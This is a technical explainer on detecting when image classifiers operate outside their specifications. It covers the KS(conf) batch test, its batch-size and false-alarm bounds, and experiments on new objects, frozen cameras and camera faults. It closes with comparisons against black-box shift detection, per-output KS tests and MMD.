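Underwood and Paillusson (2024), in *One and two sample Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart type inequalities for differing underlying distributions*, extend DKW to the case where the distributions really differ:

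P(|KS − D| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²).

Their proof uses the triangle inequality to show that KS differs from D by at most the distance between the batch's empirical distribution function and the cumulative distribution function of the distribution it came from. The DKW inequality bounds that distance.

The batch size follows. The test misses a change if KS ≤ θ, which means that KS falls short of D by at least D − θ. The probability of this is at most 2e^(−2m(D−θ)²). To keep it at or below a miss rate β, the distance D − θ must be at least √(ln(2/β)/(2m)). Inserting the formula for θ and solving for m gives

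m ≥ (√ln(2/α) + √ln(2/β))² / (2D²).

For a true gap of 0.1 and both error rates at 1%, ln(2/0.01) is 5.298, and the right-hand side is about 1,060 images. Halving the gap quadruples the batch, so a gap of 0.2 requires 265 images and a gap of 0.05 requires 4,239. With the gap at 0.1 and the miss rate still at 1%, lowering the false positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%, increases the batch by 40%, to 1,485 images.

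These sizes are sufficient but not necessary. The test misses a shift only if the batch's empirical distribution function deviates towards the reference curve, and a bound on deviations in one direction doesn't need the factor of 2 in front of the exponential. Massart's proof of the one-directional bound excluded some small deviations, and Reeve removes that restriction. The one-directional bound reduces the requirement from 1,060 images to 990. A normal approximation at the single cut-off where the gap is widest suggests that about 780 would be enough. For planning, roughly a thousand images for a gap of 0.1 is close enough.

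D is never larger than the total variation distance (TV), because TV is a maximum over all events, including "the score is at most z". For the unfamiliar animals of AwA2, where the estimated TV was below 0.2 on every network, the guarantee therefore needs more than 265 images. D equals TV when the change only moves scores down or up past some point. It can be smaller when scores move from the middle towards both ends. For example, if a change moves the fifth of Z′ values between 0.4 and 0.6 out of that range, half to each side, TV is 0.2 but D is 0.1, and the required batch is four times as large as TV alone would suggest.

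Partial changes also require large batches. If only a fraction w of the images comes from the new source, the gap shrinks to w times its full size, and the required batch grows by a factor of 1/w². A new product whose scores would produce a gap of 0.4 on their own requires 67 images if it replaces the whole stock. If it makes up a tenth of the images, the gap is 0.04, and the guarantee requires 6,623 images.

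### When the reference set is small

F is estimated from n images, so it has its own sampling error. The threshold, which is calculated as if F were the true curve of within-specs scores, does not account for this error. Sun and Lampert therefore offer the formula for the case where n is much larger than m.

The two-sample version of the KS test treats both curves as estimates. Wei and Dudley multiply the gap by √(mn/(m+n)) instead of √m, and the tail probability for a large gap is again about 2e^(−2z²). This makes it possible to work out what the one-sample threshold really does. Inserting θ = √(ln(2/α)/(2m)) gives an actual false positive rate of about

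2(α/2)^(n/(n+m)).

If n is far larger than m, the exponent is close to 1 and the rate is close to α. If n = m = 1,000, the exponent is ½, and a nominal rate of 1% becomes 2√0.005, or about 14%. Stricter targets suffer more in proportion:

| Reference images per batch image (n/m) | Actual rate at a target of 1% | Actual rate at a target of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 0.27% |
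| 5 | 2.4% | 0.052% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 0.025% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 0.012% |

Sun and Lampert used 50,000 reference images and batches of 1,000, a ratio of 50, which puts them in the last row, where the error is small. For their largest batches, of 10,000, the ratio is 5, and by this formula the one-sample threshold would give a false-alarm rate of 2.4% instead of 1%. Few users have 50,000 images that someone has checked. A shop that photographs its shelves for a day before switching the system on may well have only a thousand.

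The correction is to use the two-sample threshold,

θ ≈ √( ln(2/α) · (m+n) / (2mn) ),

which for n = m = 1,000 and α = 1% is 0.073 instead of 0.051. Wei and Dudley prove that the bound 2e^(−2z²) behind it holds for two samples of equal size whenever each has at least 458 members. For smaller equal samples, down to four, the 2 has to rise to at most 2.17, so a nominal 1% would be 1.08% at worst. For samples of unequal size they have no general proof, but a computer search over all pairs up to 200 found exceptions only where both samples had three members or fewer.

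Even the corrected rate is an average over all the reference sets that might have been collected, while a deployed system has only one. Since a reference set is itself a within-specs batch, the published thresholds also show how far a reference curve is likely to be off. For n = 1,000, half of all reference curves are off by more than 0.026 somewhere, and one in a hundred by more than 0.051. With a curve that is off by more than 0.051, the one-sample threshold would raise an alarm on about half of all within-specs batches or more until somebody recalibrated. The two-sample threshold reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because every batch is compared with the same flawed curve. If a new installation raises several alarms in its first days and nothing seems wrong with the images, a poor reference set is a likely cause.

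A small reference set also limits detection. In the batch-size calculation, N = mn/(m+n) replaces m. With 10,000 reference images, reaching an N of 1,060 takes a batch of about 1,190, only slightly more than before. With 1,000 reference images, N stays below 1,000 for any batch size, so no batch is large enough for the simple guarantee at a gap of 0.1. Beyond a certain point, collecting more reference images helps more than waiting for a larger batch.

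### Batches of a million and batches of one

Asymptotic power 1 becomes a problem in very large batches. With a million images and α = 1%, the threshold is 0.0016, and the test reliably detects a gap of 0.0033, a third of a percentage point. Real-world scores drift by that much for many harmless reasons. Sun and Lampert acknowledge that users want to hear about relevant differences, not arbitrarily small ones. The reference set would also have to grow to ten million images to stay ten times as large as the batch. They advise keeping the batch at a reasonable size or switching to the two-sample test. The two-sample test accounts for error in the reference curve, but with enough images on both sides it will also flag trivial differences.

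Another option is to choose the largest tolerable gap, δ, and raise the threshold to δ + √(ln(2/α)/(2m)). Underwood and Paillusson's inequality then limits the probability of an alarm to at most α for every true gap up to δ, if the reference curve is accurate. With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 images, the threshold rises from 0.016 to 0.066. Underwood and Paillusson leave open how far their bounds can inform significance testing. The choice of δ can't be derived from the mathematics, because it depends on how much accuracy is lost for a given shift in the scores.

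At the opposite extreme, a batch can consist of a single image. The statistic is then the larger of Z′ and 1 − Z′, and the threshold for α = 1% is 0.995. The test flags an image if its confidence is in the lowest or highest 0.5% of the reference scores. This is the confidence threshold of Hendrycks and Gimpel with half of the permitted false alarms moved to the top of the range, where foreign images are usually rarer. The test is therefore likely to do worse than the plain threshold, and the upper limit set by TV also applies to it.

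Since confidence falls more often than it rises, Sun and Lampert wonder whether an asymmetric version of the test could work with smaller batches. One candidate keeps only the second maximum in the formula, k/m − Z′_k, which grows when there are too many low scores. Under Reeve's one-directional bound, a threshold of √(ln(1/α)/(2m)) is then enough, which is 0.048 instead of 0.051 for 1,000 images. For a gap of 0.1 and error rates of 1%, the sufficient batch size falls by 7%, from 990 images to 922, but the test can no longer detect a change that only makes the network more confident.

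## What the batch test detected in experiments with new objects, frozen images and camera faults

Sun and Lampert ran these experiments on the same five ImageNet networks as before, with the same 50,000 reference images and 100,000 within-specs test images. The smallest network, MobileNet25, has about half a million parameters and mislabels 48% of ImageNet images. The most accurate, NASNetAlarge, has 94 million parameters and mislabels 17.5%. In most settings, Sun and Lampert drew 10,000 random batches and counted the alarms. They used no correct labels, so the experiments measure how reliably a test detects a change, but not how much the change reduces the network's accuracy.

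### The rival tests

The obvious alternative to KS(conf) is to average the confidence scores in a batch and raise an alarm if the average is too low. Sun and Lampert built several versions of this test.

The mean test finds its threshold by simulation. It draws many batches from the reference scores, averages each batch, and sets the threshold so that at most a fraction α of the averages fall below it. The z-test instead assumes that the averages follow a normal distribution. If the reference scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of a batch of m scores has a standard deviation of σ/√m, and for α = 1% the threshold is μ − 2.33σ/√m.

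The log-mean and log-z tests do the same with the logarithms of the scores. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the scores, as one does to combine independent probabilities, and it gives very low scores much more weight.

These four tests detect only drops in confidence. Each also has a symmetric version that adds an upper threshold and allows a false-alarm rate of α/2 on each side.

The χ² test uses the counts of predicted labels, not the confidence. For each label k, it compares the count O_k in the batch with the count E_k expected from the reference set, then sums (O_k − E_k)²/E_k over all labels. It raises an alarm if the sum is too large for a χ² distribution.

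### False alarms

Sun and Lampert measured false positive rates by running the tests only on within-specs batches of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 images, with eight target rates from 0.01% to 50%. KS(conf) kept to its target rates, as the theory requires. So did the mean and log-mean tests and their symmetric versions, whose thresholds come from simulating within-specs batches. At the 0.01% target, 10,000 batches should produce only one false alarm, so the experiment is a weak check of that rate.

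The z-test's false alarm rate often exceeded its target, especially with small batches. Sun and Lampert attribute this to the test's assumption of a normal distribution. Most confidence scores are near the top of the range, with a tail of lower ones, so the average of a few scores can fall far below μ more often than a normal distribution predicts. For example, if a network gives 90% of images a score of 0.95 and the rest 0.35, the mean is 0.89 and the standard deviation is 0.18. For batches of 10 and a target of 0.1%, the z-test's threshold is 0.714, and the average falls below this whenever at least four of the ten images score 0.35. That happens in 1.3% of batches, thirteen times the target.

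The χ² test did far worse. A common rule of thumb is that each label should have an expected count of at least five. With a thousand labels, this takes at least 5,000 images, but the largest batches had 1,000. When expected counts are tiny, one image can distort the χ² sum. If a network gave some label to only 10 of the 50,000 reference images, the expected count in a batch of 100 is 0.02, and a single image with that label adds (1 − 0.02)²/0.02, or 48. That is more than the standard deviation of the χ² distribution for a thousand labels, which is about 45.

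That leaves the mean test as the only serious alternative. Its practical drawback so far is that changing the target rate requires rerunning the simulation with the stored reference scores.

### Unfamiliar animals

The table gives the true positive rates for batches of 1,000 images at α = 1%, averaged over the five networks. The animals are the ten unfamiliar kinds in AwA2.

| Images in the batch | KS(conf) | Mean | Symmetric mean | Log-mean | Symmetric log-mean |
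|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten animals mixed | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| DAVIS video frames | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blue whale only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bobcat only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Seal only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sheep only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dolphin only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
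| Bat, giraffe, horse, rat or walrus only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The mean test did almost as well as KS(conf) on the mixture, but its detection rate was 0.00 on four of the ten animals. That is worse than chance, since random alarms would still catch 1% of the batches. The test fails this way when the average confidence rises. For example, the networks were more confident about bobcats, which they had never seen under that name, than about ordinary ImageNet pictures.

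Sun and Lampert call this behaviour unexpected and don't explain it, but a likely reason is that ImageNet has a class called "lynx, catamount", and a bobcat is a species of lynx. A network that calls a bobcat a lynx is hardly wrong, and few other labels fit. ImageNet's *browse synsets* list also contains grey whale, killer whale and sea lion, which are near relatives of two more of the animals that the mean test missed.

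KS(conf) can detect rising confidence because too many high scores increase the first maximum in its formula. The asymmetric version uses only the other maximum, so it would miss the bobcats.

The symmetric mean test also detects bobcats and seals, but adding an upper threshold does not fix every weakness of the mean test. The separate results for each network in the 2018 preprint by Sun and Lampert show that images of blue whales affected average confidence differently across networks, in ways nobody could have predicted from the photographs. On ResNet50, they lowered the average, and the plain mean test detected every batch. On MobileNet25, SqueezeNet and NASNetAlarge, they raised it, so the plain test detected nothing and the symmetric test detected every batch. On VGG19, the average hardly moved, so both mean tests scored 0.00, but KS(conf) still detected every batch because the scores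 were spread differently around the average.

The averages in the preprint differ somewhat from those in the journal, but the ranking is the same. For the mean test, the preprint reports 0.20 on both blue whales and seals, because one network in five detected each of them, while the journal reports 0.00. For the symmetric mean test on blue whales, the preprint reports 0.80 and the journal 0.43.

The results for the symmetric log-mean test are harder to believe. In the preprint, the symmetric log-z test detected every batch of bobcats on every network, while the symmetric log-mean test detected none. Both tests compare the same average with two thresholds, and with 1,000 images the simulated thresholds should be close to the calculated ones. A programming error seems the most likely explanation, so the symmetric log-mean test may be better than its results in the table. Even the symmetric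 log-z test detected only 62% of the blue whale batches and 70% of the dolphin batches.

The size of the dataset may also explain a little of KS(conf)'s perfect record. AwA2 has only about 791 photographs of each animal on average, so many of the batches of 1,000 from a single animal must contain repeats, which by themselves raise the alarm rate. By the formula for small reference sets, batches of 1,000 drawn at random from a fixed pool of 791 within-specs images would trigger the 1% test about 19% of the time. The observed rate was 100% for every animal and every network, so the score distributions almost certainly do differ.

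### How many images the new objects needed

At α = 1%, batches of 50 to 100 images were enough to detect the DAVIS video frames reliably. Detecting images of a single type of animal took batches of 50 to 1,000, depending on the animal and the network. Detecting the mixture of all ten types took batches of 1,000 to 5,000, a range that covers the rival tests as well as KS(conf).

A mixture of ten unfamiliar animals is harder to detect than most of the animals alone because the cumulative curve of a mixture is the weighted average of the curves of its parts. Bats shift the curve in one direction and bobcats in the other, so some of the differences cancel. Sun and Lampert also point out that a batch of one kind of object is less varied than ordinary data. KS(conf) detects this lack of variety, which an average does not reflect.

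DAVIS was easy to detect, which fits a pattern in single-image tests. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) separated new classes from changes in appearance and found that detectors react more to changes in appearance than to new classes. DAVIS frames look different from ImageNet's photographs, while AwA2's images look much like them.

The mean test's one advantage is that it often needs slightly fewer images than KS(conf) when confidence falls in the ordinary way. On SqueezeNet with the mixed animals, no test worked well with batches of 10. With larger batches the mean test usually did slightly better than KS(conf), but KS(conf) did better at 1,000. An operator who knew that every possible fault would lower average confidence could reasonably choose the mean test, but the bobcat results show that this is a risky assumption.

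In real use, new objects would usually appear among familiar ones, so Sun and Lampert also mixed images of one kind of animal at a time into batches of ordinary ImageNet images, in varying proportions. In the preprint, they also tried to identify the foreign images after an alarm. KS(conf) reached perfect detection at lower proportions on ResNet50 than on MobileNet25. All the tests detected bats on all the networks once their share passed a critical value. The plain mean test failed to detect bobcats at any share, because adding more of them only raised the average confidence.

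### A camera that keeps sending the same picture

Sun and Lampert imitated a frozen camera by filling each batch with copies of one image, and repeated this for every image in a dataset. KS(conf) detected every case, as follows from its formula.

All m copies have the same value of Z′; call it u. In the first maximum, u − (k−1)/m is largest at k = 1, where it equals u. In the second, k/m − u is largest at k = m, where it equals 1 − u. Therefore

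KS = max(u, 1 − u) ≥ 0.5,

whatever the picture shows. The published threshold for α = 1% is 0.669 for a batch of 5 and 0.489 for a batch of 10. With 10 images, then, every freeze triggers the alarm. With 5 it does so only if u is above 0.669 or below 0.331, which is the case for about two-thirds of within-specs pictures. For the stricter target of 0.01%, the closed formula gives a threshold below 0.5 from 20 images upwards. Sun and Lampert report reliable detection from batches of 30, so the derivation is slightly more favourable than their account.

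The tests based on averages did worse, even with 1,000 copies:

| Frozen picture from | KS(conf) | Mean | Symmetric mean | Log-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet test images | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| AwA2 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| DAVIS | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.65 |

The average confidence over a thousand copies of one picture is that picture's confidence. The mean test's threshold for 1,000 images is only about 0.07σ below μ, so the test catches a freeze on any picture whose confidence is below that threshold, which is true of 40% of the ImageNet pictures. The symmetric version misses only pictures whose confidence is within about 0.08σ of μ. A larger batch narrows this band but doesn't eliminate it.

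The test can also detect a freeze that begins partway through a batch. If a share w of the batch consists of copies, they add a jump of height w to the batch's cumulative curve, so the true gap is at least w/2. A freeze that affects a fifth of the batch therefore produces a gap of at least 0.1, which the test will almost always detect in a batch of about a thousand images.

A program that compares each image with the one before would find exact copies faster and with less computation. But KS(conf) finds them without anyone having anticipated this fault, and it still works when the copies differ slightly, as long as their scores stay close together. However, a working camera pointed at an unchanging scene also produces nearly identical scores, so it will trigger the alarm just as surely.

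### Faults in the camera and the image processing

For the remaining experiments, Sun and Lampert altered the 100,000 ImageNet test images. They blurred the images with a Gaussian filter of strength σ, added random noise of standard deviation σ to colour values between 0 and 255, and turned a percentage of the pixels black or white. To imitate wrong exposure, they multiplied either the brightness values or their distance from pure white by a factor. They also rotated and mirrored the images and swapped the red and blue channels, a common programming mistake.

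*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) lists some of these faults too, including blur and dead pixels among the failures that alter the picture. It also lists condensation, ice and heat, which can leave no picture at all, a failure that can be detected without a statistical test.

The table gives the smallest batch size at which KS(conf), with α = 1%, detected the fault in all of 10,000 batches. Sun and Lampert tried only certain sizes, such as 100, 300, 500 and 1,000, so the true minimum may be well below the figure given. A dash means that even a batch of 10,000 images was not enough for reliable detection.

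| Fault | MobileNet25 | SqueezeNet | ResNet50 | VGG19 | NASNetAlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, σ = 1 | 3,000 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Blur, σ = 2 | 100 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 300 |
| Blur, σ = 5 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Noise, σ = 5 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Noise, σ = 10 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | – | – |
| Noise, σ = 20 | 300 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 1,000 |
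| Dead pixels, 1% | 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Dead pixels, 10% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Dead pixels, 60% | 30 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Dead pixels, 80% | 30 | 30 | 50 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Under-exposure, factor 1/2 | 10,000 | 500 | 3,000 | 1,000 | – |
| Under-exposure, factor 1/5 | 300 | 100 | 300 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Over-exposure, factor 1/2 | 5,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 300 | – |
| Over-exposure, factor 1/5 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 3,000 |
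| Upside down (180°) | 300 | 100 | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| Red and blue swapped | 1,000 | 500 | 300 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Mirrored left to right | – | – | – | – | – |

An upside-down camera, the standard example of a careless installation, takes 100 to 300 images to detect. Swapped colours are hard to detect, even though such pictures look strange to a person. Over-exposure is usually easier to detect than under-exposure.

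The networks differ so much that no single batch size suits a given fault. The test needs 500 images to detect a halving of brightness with SqueezeNet and 10,000 with MobileNet25, although both are small networks for cheap devices. NASNetAlarge was the least responsive to almost every fault. Even at a quarter of the proper brightness, the test did not reliably detect the fault on this network with 10,000 images.

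Steady confidence scores under a camera fault might be a virtue if the network also kept labelling the pictures correctly. The experiments can't show whether it did so under mild faults, because Sun and Lampert had no labels to check. For dead pixels, steady scores are certainly not a virtue. As the share of dead pixels grew to 60%, NASNetAlarge became less confident, as expected, and the test could detect the fault from a batch of 30 images. At 80%, the scores returned to roughly their normal distribution, and the test needed 1,000 images. When every pixel was randomly black or white, the network was more confident on average than on undamaged photographs, and it labelled every image "window screen".

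KS(conf) needed only 50 of these pure noise images to detect the problem. Their scores were high but bunched together, while the scores of undamaged photographs spread over the whole range. The test therefore reacted to the lack of variety, much as it does with a frozen picture. The AUC for single images was just 0.58.

ResNet50 has a milder version of the same problem. Its AUC fell from 0.75 with 10% of the pixels dead to 0.60 with 60% dead, because some images had regained high scores. Its confidence also partly recovered under very strong blur. A threshold on single scores therefore becomes less useful as these faults get worse. The batch test is barely affected, since it needs 50 images to detect 60% dead pixels and 30 to detect the strongest blur.

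### Whether a thousand images are enough

In Sun and Lampert's summary table, batches of 1,000 images were enough to detect new objects and frozen images with a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of at most 1%. For camera faults, 36 of the 235 tabulated combinations of fault, strength and network needed more than 1,000 images, and in 18 of these even 10,000 were too few. Half of the 36 involved NASNetAlarge. Sun and Lampert's conclusion that 1,000 images sufficed in all test scenarios therefore does not hold for the camera faults.

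Five of the 18 complete failures are the harmless mirrored images. Most of the others are weak noise or moderately wrong exposure. These faults quite possibly did little harm, but that is a guess without labels.

The inequality from the previous section gives a better rule for choosing the batch size than a fixed number. Detecting a change in all of 10,000 batches requires a miss rate of around 0.01% or less. With that miss rate and α = 1%, the sufficient batch size is about 14.8/D², where D is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. Sun and Lampert report the total variation distance (TV) instead of D, but the two should be close when scores mostly move downwards. For slight blur on SqueezeNet, the TV was 0.27, which gives 204 images, and the smallest successful size they list is 300. For noise of strength 20 on NASNetAlarge, the TV was 0.04, which gives about 9,300 images, and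 the experiment needed 10,000. For the weakest noise, the TV was 0.03, which gives more than 16,000 images, a larger batch than any they tried.

The formula also implies that a test on a batch of 1,000 will almost never miss a gap of 0.12 or more, but it may miss smaller ones. Whether a particular fault produces a gap that large depends on the network, and the table suggests that this is hard to predict.

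### Later evidence from newer networks

The five networks Sun and Lampert used date from 2014 to 2018. Later studies have tested methods related to KS(conf) on newer networks, but with too many changes to count as direct replications.

*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) is the closest study. It used ImageNet with a better-trained ResNet50 (80% accuracy instead of 75%), MobileNetV3-S and a small vision transformer, ViT-T, on batches of 10 to 1,000 images. One of the tests it tried, similar to the symmetric mean test, compares the average confidence of the batch with that of the reference set. The paper's own detector scores each image using the entropy of the softmax vector, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. It then checks at each of ten cut-offs whether too few images in the batch score above the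 cut-off. This resembles a coarse, one-sided KS test.

Comparing average confidence again failed to detect photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes, taken from a collection called ImageNet-O. On ResNet50, this comparison had an AUC of 0.42 with 1,000 images, no better than guessing, while the test with ten cut-offs reached 0.99 with only 50 images. In one batch shown by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, the share of images above the cut-off dropped most around the cut-off that 40% of ordinary images exceed, and did not drop at the one that 90% exceed. The batch had too few high scores but no surplus of very low ones. An average can easily miss such a change, and VGG19 probably reacted to blue whales in a similar way.

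The average did much better on the other networks. Over all the changes that Bar-Shalom and colleagues tried, including noise, rotation and adversarial images, its AUC with batches of 1,000 was 0.88 on ResNet50, 0.98 on MobileNetV3-S and 0.99 on the transformer ViT-T. Their own detector, which looks at the shape of the distribution, scored 1.00, 0.99 and 0.99, so it had no visible advantage on the transformer with large batches. These figures are rough because they come from 15 random splits of the data, and AUC doesn't measure whether a test would keep to a chosen false positive rate.

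Some of the odder behaviour may not carry over to newer networks. *In or Out?* (2023) tested vision transformers on synthetic pictures, such as plain black or grey ones. For a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, a simple confidence threshold passed all of these tests. NASNetAlarge's confidence about random pixels is specific to that network and perhaps a few like it.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, ran KS tests on the internal features of ResNet18, ResNet50 and the transformer ViT-B/16 instead of on their confidence scores, using batches of 16, 32 and 64 aerial photographs. A natural shift, from one collection of aerial photographs to another with the same kinds of scene, cut ResNet18's accuracy from 98% to 84%. Detection generally improved with batch size, but the same detector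 behaved differently from one network to the next, as KS(conf) had. The detection rates count only alarms on shifted batches, so a test that also raised too many false alarms would still score well.

*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) monitors the entropy of the softmax vector under 15 kinds of image damage, but it uses ResNet-20, a small, older network designed for the small images of CIFAR-10.

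Anyone with a newer network can repeat the experiment on it, because the experiment needs no labels and no images from other sources. They can apply the same faults to some within-specs images, run them through the network, and find how large a batch the test needs to detect each fault. The public repository, *A Light-Weight Test if a ConvNet Operates Outside of Its Specifications*, contains the code for KS(conf) and the competing tests, and links to the five networks' scores on 78 versions of the test images.

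## Testing more of the output, and other ways to compare batches

KS(conf) keeps only the confidence score of each image and discards the rest of the softmax output, including the predicted label. It therefore cannot detect that images of buses have replaced images of cats if the scores stay the same, although the predicted labels would reveal the change. The full softmax vector also shows how the network divides the remaining probability among the other labels, and a fault may change that division without changing the confidence score.

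Tests that need the full output vector work only if the classifier reports it, so they suit fewer commercial products than KS(conf) does.

### Black box shift detection

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. For months it finds the disease in about 0.1% of patients, then in 5% during one week of January. The network is the same, so the patients must have changed. *Black box shift detection* tests for such a change by comparing the distribution of a classifier's outputs on recent images with the distribution on reference images. It needs no access to the classifier's internals.

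Their theory assumes *label shift*, which means that the mix of true labels changes but images with a given label look as they did before. Suppose a network calls 90% of wine bottles "wine" and also calls 20% of vegetables "wine". Under label shift, these rates stay fixed. If the true share of wine is q, the share of images that the network labels "wine" is

0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.7q.

The predicted share therefore changes if and only if the true share does. We can also calculate the true share from the predicted one. If the predicted share has fallen from 55% to 34%, the true share has fallen from 50% to 20%. With K labels, a K-by-K table called the confusion matrix replaces the two rates. The argument still holds if the matrix is invertible, so that only one true mix fits each predicted mix. The argument fails for a network that labels half of the wine and half of the vegetables as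 "wine", because its predicted share of wine stays at 50% whatever customers buy.

A blurred lens violates the label-shift assumption, and a new product violates the assumption that every label in use also occurs in the training data. For such changes, black box shift detection guarantees only that if the output distribution has changed, the images have changed too, which KS(conf) also guarantees.

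Lipton and colleagues tried the test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They removed some of the fives from the training and reference data but not from the test data, and applied a KS test to a small network's outputs. When they removed half of the fives, the KS test detected the difference more often than a test on the images themselves. It performed almost as well as an ideal test that used the true labels, and it improved when they trained the network for longer.

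### One test for each class, and its price

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, extend the idea to the whole softmax vector. Each of the K outputs, one per label, is a single number, so they can use a two-sample KS test to compare its values in the batch with those in the reference set. They test every output and raise an alarm if any test finds a large enough gap.

More tests mean more chances of a false alarm. With 1,000 labels and a false positive rate of 1% per test, each within-specs batch would raise an average of ten false alarms. To keep the overall false positive rate at or below α, the *Bonferroni correction* runs each of the K tests at a rate of α/K. The probability that at least one test raises a false alarm cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, which is K · α/K = α. This holds even if the tests are dependent, as they are here because the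 outputs always sum to 1.

To find the price, replace α with α/K in the threshold formula for KS(conf):

θ ≈ √( ln(2K/α) / (2m) ).

The table uses α = 1%. Its last column gives the batch size that guarantees a miss rate of at most 1% when the true gap is 0.1.

| Number of tests | Threshold for 1,000 images | Images needed for a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.051 | 1,060 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 1,280 |
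| 100 | 0.070 | 1,485 |
| 1,000 | 0.078 | 1,680 |

Running a thousand tests raises the threshold by half and the required batch size by 58%. These increases are small because K appears only inside a logarithm. The increase in batch size is offset if at least one output has a gap 26% larger than the gap in the confidence scores.

This is easy when a batch contains only one kind of object. The ImageNet networks probably classified bobcats as lynxes. If 90% of bobcats get a higher output for "lynx" than almost any ordinary image does, the gap in that output is about 0.9, and 21 images are enough. Testing confidence alone required 50 to 1,000 images for a single kind of animal.

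A frozen camera is even easier to detect. In a network whose thousand labels are about equally common, each output averages about 0.001 over the reference images, so at most 1% of them can reach 0.1 on any one output. If the network labels the frozen picture with a confidence of at least 0.1, all its copies lie in the top 1% for that output, so the gap is at least 0.99. Seven copies are then enough to trigger the alarm, while KS(conf) needs ten to catch every freeze.

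The KS statistic depends only on the order of the values, so even tiny outputs count. If noise raises the output for "tennis ball" from a millionth to a hundred-thousandth on most images, the gap can be large although no prediction changes. (The classifier has to report such small numbers accurately. Rounding to three decimals would turn most of them into zeros.)

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Separate tests cannot detect a change in how the outputs combine if each output keeps its own distribution. *Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, compares whole vectors. It starts from a measure of similarity between two vectors x and y, called a kernel:

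κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ).

The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between the vectors in the two groups. The statistic combines three averages:

MMD² = (average κ within the batch) + (average κ within the reference set) − 2 · (average κ between the two).

If both groups come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the distributions differ, images tend to resemble their own group more than the other, and the result is positive. With a frozen camera, for example, every pair of images within the batch has a similarity of 1.

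MMD has no universal table of thresholds, so a permutation test is used instead. The test pools the two groups, splits the pool at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives an MMD value at least as large as the original groups did. MMD also compares every pair of images, about two million pairs for two groups of 1,000.

### The comparison on small images

Rabanser and colleagues compared these tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which each have ten labels. They added noise to the images, rotated, shifted and zoomed them, applied small adversarial changes designed to mislead the network, removed images of one class, and combined some of these changes. They tested most changes at three levels, affecting 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned. The target false positive rate was 5%.

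The experiments covered the softmax outputs of a ResNet-18, raw pixels, and several ways of compressing an image to 32 numbers. One of these was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, tested both with and without training. The experiments also included a domain classifier, a network trained to tell batch images from reference images. The table gives the share of changes that each test detected, by batch size.

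| What the test compares | Test | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs | KS per output | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Raw pixels | KS per pixel | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Trained autoencoder | KS per number | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Untrained autoencoder | KS per number | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Predicted labels | χ² | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
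| Domain classifier | Better than guessing? | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Softmax outputs | MMD | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.50 | – |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | – |

Among the KS tests, the one on the softmax outputs performed best at every batch size. MMD performed best on the features of the untrained autoencoder, where it did slightly better than the softmax KS test with 10 images and worse with 100 or more. Rabanser and colleagues ran MMD on at most 1,000 images because of the computation it needs. They were surprised that simple tests with such a heavy correction did about as well. The predicted labels come from the same network as the softmax outputs but did far worse, so much of the useful information must be in the probabilities.

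Removing images of one class is a pure label shift, which the theory covers, but it was among the hardest changes to detect. The per-output KS test detected 40% of these cases with 1,000 images and 70% with 10,000. The size of the gaps explains these rates. Removing all the zeros, which are a tenth of the data, produces a gap of at most 0.1. Removing half of them produces a gap of at most 0.047, and removing a tenth of them produces one of at most 0.009. With ten outputs and α = 5%, the threshold for 1,000 images is at least 0.055, so the test should detect the first case, usually miss the second, and almost always miss the third. With 10,000 images, it should detect the first two of the three.

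The test also found an unplanned, slight difference in distribution between MNIST's official training and test images. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. An operator who takes the reference set from one source and assumes that another source matches it may get alarms from similar differences.

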